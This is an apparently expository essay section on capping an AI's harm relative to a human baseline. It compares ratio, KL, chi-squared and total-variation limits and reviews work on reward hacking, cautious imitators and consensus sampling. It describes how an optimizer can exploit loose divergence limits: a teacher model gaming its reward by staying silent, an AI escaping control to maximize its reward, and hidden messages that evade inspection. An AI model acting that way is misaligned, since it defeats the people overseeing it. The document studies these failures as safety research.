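A designer who wants to cap the multiple at ten over an AI's lifetime can quantilize whole plans, as Taylor's AI did with pairs. Carey did this in the three game experiments by treating a complete way of playing as a single action and scoring it over the whole game. The designer can also keep the decisions separate and, if there are T of them, lower the multiple for each to the T-th root of ten, which is about 1.26 for ten decisions, 1.023 for 100 and 1.0023 for 1,000.

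Either way, the AI becomes less useful. If Taylor's number game goes on for 100 rounds, the average totals are roughly as follows:

| Method | Average total score | Limit on the lifetime multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the human | 50 | 1 |
| Discard the worst 2.3% in each round | 51.1 | 10 |
| Choose from the top tenth of whole runs | 55.1 | 10 |
| Choose from the top tenth in each round | 95 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

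Under the same lifetime cap, choosing among whole runs gains more than slightly adjusting every round, but it still gains only 5 points, while a cap on each round allows 45. The gap widens as runs get longer, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over many rounds, so even the top tenth of human runs are close to average.

The difference is greater for work that needs many good steps in a row. Suppose a cure for a disease takes 20 successive insights, and a human researcher has a one in ten chance of each. A cap of ten on each step lets the AI succeed every time, while a cap of ten on the whole project limits its chance of success to 10⁻¹⁹. A participant in an online discussion of quantilizers made this point about curing cancer. A chain of very good actions soon leads to situations no human would reach, so the usual guarantee no longer holds, but reaching new situations was the purpose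 of building the AI. The same arithmetic applies to a disaster that takes 20 equally unlikely steps.

Recent evidence suggests that penalties on the states an AI visits can have a similar drawback. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in four small grid games whether any strength of penalty would rank a policy trained on the true score above both a safe starting policy and a policy trained on the flawed score. Across two kinds of policy and ten training runs of each, a suitable strength existed in only 23 of 80 cases. In the other 57, no penalty could rule out the exploit and still favour the policy trained on the true score over the starting one. One of the games involved watering tomatoes, as did one of the simulations in which Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded, so the result probably depends a good deal on the starting policy and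 the details of the game.

Designers can also divide a lifetime multiple unevenly among decisions. A lifetime multiple of 1,024 permits ten decisions with a multiple of 2, provided the AI copies the human on all the others. Some designs limit the KL divergence, which is an average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, over the AI's lifetime. An uneven division works well when a few decisions matter much more than the rest and the AI can identify them.

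A cap on each decision may stop working after the first few decisions if the AI builds agents that don't follow its decision rule. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem. A cap on whole plans limits this too, because the AI is at most m times as likely as the human to choose a plan that involves building an unrestricted successor. But the cap covers the whole period only if the AI follows the plan it drew. If it draws a new plan every week, it makes 52 selections in a year, and a multiple of ten for each allows a multiple of up to 10⁵² for the year.

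## Which measures of closeness to human behaviour give a finite multiple

Developers of language models often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. The usual penalty does not cap relative harm because it limits only the average departure from the reference, so a rare disaster can still become hundreds of millions of times more likely. To get a finite multiple for every kind of harm, designers have to limit the largest ratio of the model's probabilities to the reference's.

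The penalty applies during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to earn a higher reward U, such as a predicted approval rating. With β for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the reference}$$

Suppose for now that the reference model imitates the human baseline perfectly, which no real model does.

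### Four measures of distance

Write h(a) for the reference's probability of taking action a, and P(a) for the AI's.

- The **largest probability ratio** is the greatest factor by which the AI raises the probability of any action.
- **KL divergence** is the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the actions the AI takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.
- **Chi-squared divergence** is the average of the ratio itself over the AI's actions, minus one.
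- **Total variation distance** is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event.

The table applies them to the delivery example, where the 0.1-quantilizer changes the driver's probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

| Measure | Formula | Quantilizer against driver |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | $\max_a P(a)/h(a)$ | 10 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_a P(a)\ln\big(P(a)/h(a)\big)$ | 0.98 nats |
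| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum_a P(a)^2/h(a) - 1$ | 4.36 |
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac12\sum_a \lvert P(a)-h(a)\rvert$ | 0.45 |

For an AI that copied the driver exactly, the ratio would be 1 and the other three measures would be 0.

### A disaster with a probability of one in a billion

Suppose the reference would cause a certain disaster with probability p = 10⁻⁹, and let x be the AI's probability of causing it. If no ratio may exceed 22,026, then

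$$x \le 22{,}026 \times p \approx 0.00002$$

A quantilizer obeys this kind of limit. An AI that keeps every ratio below 22,026 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 22,025 and a KL divergence of at most 10 nats, since 22,026 is just under e¹⁰. But an AI can meet either of those divergence limits and still exceed a ratio of 22,026 for rare events.

For KL divergence, we can sort everything that might happen into "disaster" and "no disaster". Merging outcomes in this way never increases the divergence, so a limit of 10 nats implies

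$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \le 10$$

The largest x that satisfies this is about 0.52. When the disaster happens, the logarithm of the ratio is about 20.1, twice the limit. Otherwise it is about −0.7, and the weighted average is 10. An AI within the limit can therefore cause the disaster more than half the time, over 500 million times as often as the reference. With a limit of 20 nats, x could be 0.97.

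The same sorting works for chi-squared divergence. With a limit of 22,000,

$$\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le 22{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad x \le p + \sqrt{22{,}000\,p(1-p)} \approx 0.005$$

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, so a limit of 0.01 gives x ≤ p + 0.01, or about 0.01 when p is small. This limit is much stricter than the other three in most respects. For example, a ratio limit of 22,026 guarantees only that the total variation distance is below 0.99996, which rules out almost nothing.

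An AI can reach each of these maximums by behaving exactly as the reference would whenever it does not cause the disaster. The next table applies the same four limits to disasters of different rarity.

| Reference's probability | Ratio 22,026 | KL 10 nats | Chi-squared 22,000 | Total variation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
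| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000002 | 0.39 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

From the second row down, each step makes the disaster a thousand times rarer. The largest x allowed then falls to a thousandth of its previous value under the ratio limit and to about a thirtieth under the chi-squared limit. It stays at two thirds or more under the KL limit and hardly changes under the total variation limit. As the disaster gets rarer, the multiple x/p grows without bound under every limit except the ratio limit.

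A finite KL limit does rule out any event that the reference would never cause, because the divergence is infinite if h(a) is zero and P(a) is not. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation. But language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so the guarantee covers little of what they might write.

### Total variation and the top-scoring action

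Cohen and colleagues also prove that an AI maximizing its score under a total variation limit raises the probability only of score-maximizing actions. If it raised the probability of any other action, it could shift a little of that probability to a score-maximizing action and increase its score without increasing its distance from the reference, so its behaviour wouldn't have been optimal. The result holds even if the reference is a perfectly trustworthy human.

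In the earlier example of a thousand plans, the harmful plan has the top score. With a limit of 0.01, the AI drops the ten worst-scoring plans and moves their probability to the harmful one, raising its chance from 0.001 to 0.011. Expected harm is then eleven times the human's, while the average score rises by only ten points. A 0.1-quantilizer raises the average score by 450 points, with expected harm ten times the human's.

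A total variation limit can still be useful if harm has a known ceiling. If no action can do more than 100 units of harm, a limit of 0.01 means the AI's expected harm is at most one unit above the human's. But the same limit allows the AI's probability of causing a catastrophe to be up to one percentage point higher than the human's, which is far too much.

### Penalties and budgets

Developers usually subtract a penalty and don't set a firm limit. When the reward is bounded, the penalty can produce a finite multiple in theory. The behaviour that maximizes the penalized objective is

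$$P(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} h(a')\,e^{U(a')/\beta}}$$

If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the sum in the denominator is at least 1, so no ratio can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two small language models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One set of runs used penalties of β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The theoretical limit on the ratio is 2.7 for β = 1, 22,026 for β = 0.1, and about 485 million for β = 0.05.

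A right-or-wrong reward also sets a second limit. If the reference answers a question correctly with probability s, the ideal model makes no answer more than 1/s times as likely as the reference does, because it can at most spread all its probability over the correct answers. For a question that the reference gets right one time in ten, this limit is ten. As β shrinks, the ideal model approaches a quantilizer with q = s.

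Real training may fall far short of this ideal. Nobody can compute the divergence over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that some common ways of using the estimate don't apply the intended penalty. One method adds the log ratio of each sampled answer to the quantity that training minimizes. The corrections average out to zero, so training proceeds roughly as if there were no penalty. Several of these runs became unstable. The usual version of GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, also fails to optimize the intended objective, although it trained stably. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward applies the right penalty, and it produced better models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

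It also matters whether developers count divergence per token (a word or part of a word) or over a whole conversation. The total is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues set a fixed limit on the total divergence in each conversation for a language model playing a teacher. The model learned to reply with silence. Its first few replies used up much of the limit, and staying silent after that added almost no divergence. When they doubled the conversation from 256 to 512 tokens under the same total limit, silent replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The behaviour was no closer to normal, even though the average divergence per token had halved. They advise developers to watch the total.

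### Heavy-tailed errors

If the reward has no ceiling, even the ideal penalty may fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

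They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, an AI can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. It behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous reward. The proof raises the chance of exceeding t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is about

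$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\text{reference's chance of exceeding } t}$$

Suppose the reference's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and c = 10. For t = 1,000, the AI raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the reference's chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

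If true value is light-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues assume, its average must return to the reference's level as the divergence approaches zero. The AI can therefore earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. "Catastrophic" in their title refers to this failure to improve and doesn't imply mass death.

If harm is heavy-tailed, the theorem implies that an AI could raise expected harm to any level while its KL divergence stayed close to zero, so no KL limit above zero holds expected harm to a finite multiple of the human's. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so an AI trader could copy human traders on almost every trade and still have an enormous expected loss. A ratio limit would hold that loss to a fixed multiple of the human's.

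Light-tailed errors cause much less trouble. If they are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the ideal AI's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an AI that acts like the reference but keeps only outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer with a very small q behaves similarly, so heavy-tailed errors could leave it no more useful than the human, although its harm cap would still hold.

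To find out which kind of error real systems have, they tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with Starling alone. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would fool Starling. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

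This is reassuring about those two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. In practice, errors also seem to depend on true value, while the more hopeful theorems assume they don't. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well. They add that training may never find the extreme policies in their proofs, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. However, capping a trader's reward would remove its incentive to care about very large gains and losses.

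### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare actions far more heavily. If an AI always takes an action that the reference takes once in a billion times, the KL divergence is 20.7 and the chi-squared divergence is about a billion. If the reference took the action half as often, the KL divergence would rise by 0.7 and the chi-squared divergence would double.

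Their theorem starts from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured over the starting policy's behaviour. Let both gains be measured in standard deviations under that policy, and let χ² be the divergence in the situations the AI reaches and the actions it takes there. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

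For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the guarantee allows it to fall by as much as 0.5. Designers can't observe the true reward, so they would have to estimate the correlation. Still, the theorem gives them a reason to trust moderate improvements in the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in the four simulations described earlier and in a chatbot test, where a large reward model supplied the "true" score and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The figures are median true scores, as in the earlier table. In the simulations, both penalties cover situations as well as actions.

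| Test | Starting policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

With no penalty, the chatbot's score fell to 9.16, so either penalty was far better than none. The chi-squared penalty did better than the KL penalty in all five tests, but its lead in the chatbot test was smaller than the spread between KL runs. When the penalty covered only situations, KL did better in traffic control and pandemic response.

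For harm itself, a chi-squared limit gives a guarantee that lies between those of the other measures. With c for harm, it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c] + \sqrt{\chi^2 \times \text{Var}_{\text{human}}[c]}$$

Suppose the one-in-a-billion disaster does 1,000,000 units of harm, so that the human's expected harm is 0.001. A chi-squared limit of 22,000 allows the AI an expected harm of about 4,700, while a ratio limit of 22,026 allows only 22. If human harm is heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance, the chi-squared limit puts no bound on the AI's expected harm, but the ratio limit still does as long as the human's average harm is finite.

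### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, describes dropping the penalty as common practice because it allows less restricted updates. It reports that doing so caused neither instability nor over-optimization, in which a model's reward rises while its real quality falls. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to reason with tools, sets the penalty's strength to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on science and mathematics, omits the penalty because the model and a reference copy would not both fit in the memory of the two graphics processors it used.

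Other developers keep the penalty but vary its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a KL term with a corrected estimate and reports that the best strength varies by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. One likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer, so the reward contains fewer errors than a prediction of human approval. This reasoning applies less well to an AI that acts through tools, because a program may confirm that the task is complete but miss damage done along the way.

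Some developers use KL divergence mainly to keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. The KL term in that experiment penalized distance from the recent version of the model that had generated the training data, not from a human-like reference. GRPO also discourages large changes in probability ratios at each update, but these too are measured against a recent version of the model. If each update raised the probability of some action by a factor of 1.2, 55 updates would raise it by a factor of more than 22,026.

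These recipes come from developers who publish their methods, and developers of closed models may do something else. A model trained without the penalty may also still be close to its reference. But a lack of visible problems is weak evidence about rare events, since a test of a million answers would probably miss a disaster whose probability had risen from one in a billion to one in ten million.

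The newest DeepSeek models use KL divergence for a different purpose, which is to combine several specialist models into one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers first train the specialists by reinforcement learning, with settings close to those of earlier work. They then train the final model to minimize its KL divergence from more than ten of these specialists, on text that the final model itself writes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same general method. The final model therefore stays close to models that have already learned to pursue rewards, and even a perfect match would copy any dangerous habits they had learned.

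## What happens when the human baseline is learned from data

Capping an AI's harm relative to a model of a human limits its harm relative to the real human only if the model is accurate about harmful actions. Nobody knows the true probabilities of a person's actions, so designers have to train an imitator on records of what people did and use its predictions as the baseline. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is then at most 100 times as likely as the imitator to take any given action. If the imitator is 90,000 times as likely as the human to take some action, the quantilizer can be nine million times as likely as the human to take it.

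Errors of that size are hard to avoid for actions that people almost never take. Suppose the delivery driver didn't cross the pedestrian square on any of 1,000 recorded mornings. A driver who crosses it one morning in a billion is only about 1.2 times as likely to produce that record as one who crosses it one morning in 5,000. An imitator that starts by giving both rates equal weight will therefore put the chance of a crossing on the next morning at about 1 in 11,000. If the true rate is one in a billion, that prediction is about 90,000 times too high.

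Ordinary training does little to correct this. It teaches the imitator to give high probability to what people do, but giving a small probability to something they never do barely increases the training loss. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain the problem in terms of KL divergence, which depends on whose actions one averages over. Suppose a human never presses a certain button and the imitator gives it a 0.5% chance. Training reduces the divergence averaged over the human's actions, which is only 0.005 nats here. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human.

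### A policy that waits for something new

The main theorem of that paper concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the human's behavior. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes human actions. An optimizer then maximizes a score U under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator.

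Suppose an event E happens for the first time. The theorem states that for any target below the best achievable expected score, some policy beats the target while staying close to the imitator from then on. The proof shows that the divergence, in bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats), is less than

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(n) + d$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a job. K(U) is for computing the score, K(E) is for recognizing the event, and K(n) is for producing a number that fixes the target. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. The proof runs as follows:

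1. Take any program that predicts the human. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that predicts that the human will start pursuing the target score.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first program's.
3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
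4. Every program has such a partner. Together the partners hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
5. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives each course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the score-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ bits, and so is its average.

The limit doesn't depend on how long the AI goes on pursuing the score, because the switch counts as a surprise only once. The AI can also copy the imitator until E happens, which leaves its whole allowance for later. The switch uses little of that allowance because a few lines of code can describe "take the actions that lead to the most reward", however complicated the actions turn out to be.

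Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that could get the most reward by escaping human control and permanently setting its own reward to the maximum. If the limit is loose enough, the AI could do this even if the people in the training data never would.

Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so that the imitator gives the switch a chance of at least one in a million. A KL limit of 14 nats then lets the AI make the switch every time. A ratio limit is stricter. If the imitator's chance is one in a million, a cap of ten on the AI's whole future lets the AI switch at most once in 100,000 times. But if the real human would never make the switch, even a chance of one in 100,000 is an infinite multiple of the human's.

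### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula for Δ. More data makes the imitator better at predicting people in familiar situations, but a program and its partner agree about all of those. Data matters only because the simple events it contains can no longer count as new. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life.

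There is always some simple event that has not happened yet. For example, the AI reaches its millionth step only once, and "one million" is a short description. Later round numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, also have short descriptions. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows, in the long run, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed, so collecting vastly more data hardly loosens the limit.

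The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and real neural networks may rule out behaviour that this imitator would keep open. The theorem also shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, and training might not find it. Cohen and colleagues grant that the algorithm is unrealistic, but they regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction. They argue that if even this kind of prediction fails, better predictors shouldn't be trusted to fix the problem. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

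### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In 2024 the same researchers looked for a milder version of the failure in Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the best language models available. The original model played a student, and a version trained further by reinforcement learning played a teacher. After each reply from the student, a small language model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The teacher's total KL allowance was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

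This is the experiment described earlier in which the teacher said almost nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher also stopped leaving a blank line between turns, so even more replies fit. Ten nats were too few for that change, and the teacher was silent less consistently.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, then compared pairs of conversations.

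| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10-nat teacher | Untrained, 84.7% | Untrained, 71.0% |
| Untrained model against 20-nat teacher | Untrained, 88.7% | Untrained, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

If one real conversation in 22,026 contained a teacher like this, an AI that always behaved that way would be about 10 nats from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such teachers are even that common, since they would have to repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The AI teacher that was 10 nats from the model imitating people was therefore probably more than 10 nats from people themselves.

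The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer steering an imitator into silence, a simple behaviour that people rarely exhibit. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result doesn't confirm that the highest-scoring policies are generally simple. The evidence also comes from just six trained teachers and one fairly weak judge.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

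As a remedy, the paper proposes replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the human assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose. It weights each model by how well that model has predicted the human's choices so far, including the answers to the imitator's questions. It then ranks the models by weight and counts a model as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it.

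Suppose an imitator of the van driver has four models, with weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. It drops the fourth model, whose weight is less than 5% of the total, and keeps the others.

| Route | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ring road | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| School street | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.70, so the imitator asks the driver on 30% of mornings. It never takes the school street on its own, because model B assigns that route zero probability. If model A is correct, the driver still takes it on 5% of the mornings when the imitator asks, or 1.5% of all mornings.

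Cohen and colleagues proved their results for a world that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that a learner could start again after each mistake, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash.

Their first result is that the imitator asks less and less often. Let θ be its probability of asking at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the true model of the human. Then

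$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; S = \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays forever among the models the imitator keeps. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but weakens the limit on how often it asks.

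### How loose the safety guarantee is

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the human's. Asking the human for help adds at most θ times the human's probability, so the total at a single decision is at most (1 + θ) times the human's, or 1.3 times in the van example.

Over many decisions, these factors multiply. Suppose the probability of asking at step t is 1/√t. The cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum, as the theorem requires. But after a million steps, when the imitator has asked only about 2,000 times, the limit on the multiple has more than 800 digits.

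The paper's own guarantee about rare events is similarly weak. Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps when the human makes every choice. Apart from the small chance that the true model drops out, and ignoring a minor correction, the event's probability with the imitator in charge is at most

$$\frac{t^2 S}{\big(\ln \frac{t^2 S}{27\,p}\big)^3}$$

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. The next table includes the correction and uses a t²S of one million, which is far more favourable than any realistic case.

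| Human's probability | Limit for the cautious imitator | Limit under a multiple of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.085 | 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.011 | 10⁻¹⁹⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.0013 | 10⁻³⁹⁹ |

Doubling the number of zeros in the human's probability only divides the imitator's limit by about eight.

The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. In a toy test, the human chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, deciding at random whether each restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star. Each client wanted these features to appear at particular frequencies and would quit once the evidence that the restaurants didn't match those frequencies reached 100 to 1. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the human and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients requested a restaurant on about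 three steps in eight, so the human handled roughly one request in 25.

For the same settings, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem would then rule out the imitator being certain to cause an event only if the human causes that event less than once in 10ⁿ runs, where n is about 27 quintillion. The guarantee is valuable as a proof that such imitators can exist in a world without resets, but it gives no useful numbers for designing one.

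All these results also assume that one of the imitator's models describes the human exactly. The toy test met this condition by design, but Cohen and colleagues accept that real models will always differ from the person in some way. They hope a model close to the truth would be enough, but haven't proved it. If every model the imitator keeps leaves out the driver's habit of avoiding the school on sports day, their predictions may agree, and the imitator will then take the route past the school without asking.

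### Building a more capable AI on the cautious imitator

A good imitator does about as well as the human, and designers usually want something better. The imitator's worst-case rule comes from Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent. They argued informally that this agent could significantly outperform some mentors, but proved it only for a toy case.

The 2024 paper instead uses the cautious imitator as the baseline for an optimizer. As long as the true model is among the kept models, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the human's. An AI whose KL divergence from the cautious imitator is at most 10 nats is therefore within 10 nats of the human too. Errors in learning the baseline then don't loosen the limit, though a KL limit still doesn't cap the AI's harm at a finite multiple of the human's.

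A ratio limit on the same baseline would give a finite multiple, since ten times the cautious imitator's probability is at most ten times the human's. In the van example, the AI could take the ring road every morning without asking the driver, because ten times 0.10 is 1, but it could never take the school street. If the models disagreed so much that their lowest probabilities added up to less than a tenth, the AI would sometimes have to ask or do nothing.

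Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for anything as complex as human language. An ensemble of separately trained networks could substitute for the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible kind of human. They also expect the baseline to limit how far the AI can surpass people. In addition, someone has to be available to answer the AI's questions.

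### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An AI could also decide when to ask by checking how much a situation resembles earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. It never observes the chances, so it can learn only from what the mentor does.

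Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They also give an algorithm for the case where the mentor's behaviour comes from a family of rules that a learner could master in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Over time, the algorithm's rate of asking falls to zero, and so does the gap between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

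This approach doesn't need a list of weighted models, and it covers situations that never repeat exactly. But its guarantee is about the difference between the agent's and the mentor's probabilities of causing harm, and a relative harm cap has to limit their ratio. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe one time in a billion and the gap has shrunk to one in 1,000, the agent could still be a million times as likely as the mentor to cause one.

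### Calibrating a ratio limit from records

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical method. It starts from a *safe policy*, such as a model already in use, whose probabilities can be computed exactly. It then caps each action's probability under a second policy, trained for high reward, at β times the safe policy's, and rescales the results to add up to one.

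Rescaling can raise the final multiple above β. Suppose the safe policy is the van driver's, which takes the school street 5% of the time, and the trained policy takes it 98% of the time and each of the other two routes 1%. With β = 2, the school street's share falls to 0.10 and the others stay at 0.01 each. After rescaling, the AI takes the school street 83% of the time, almost 17 times as often as the driver.

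The method sets β using a record of the safe policy's actions and the harm each one caused. It estimates the new policy's harm by weighting each entry by how much more likely the new policy is than the safe policy to take that action. It starts with a very small β and raises it until this estimate, plus an allowance for the next unseen case, reaches a tolerance the user has chosen. The expected harm of the next decision is then at most that tolerance plus a term that measures how much β would change if one entry in the record were different.

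In one test, a tiny language model designed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles designing molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept violations near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These are mild harms, and the method would work poorly for rare ones. If the worst harm is 1 and the tolerance is one in a million, the method needs about a million entries just to cover the allowance for the next case. Designers also have to recognize a harm to record it, whereas a quantilizer's cap covers harms that nobody has identified. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average over situations and depends on the mix of situations staying stable. An AI that waits for an unprecedented situation would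 exploit this weakness.

### Replacing the human with several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do without a human baseline and compare several AI models with one another. They want protection from harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a subtle security hole planted in a long program. Their method assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, but it doesn't need to know which ones. It also uses a whole number R, the maximum number of attempts:

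1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models, of which two are safe and one always gives a harmful answer, and s = 2.

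| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| Harmless B | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.1995 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |

A model picked at random would give the harmful answer about a third of the time. Consensus sampling draws that answer just as often but accepts only 0.3% of those draws, because two of the models assign it such a low probability. When it draws either harmless answer, it accepts it about 60% of the time.

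In any one attempt, the chance of returning a given answer equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safest. Over R attempts, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This finite multiple holds for every definition of harm, with the safe models replacing the human as the baseline.

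Let Z be the sum of the last column, which is 0.4005 here. The method returns nothing with probability (1 − Z)^R.

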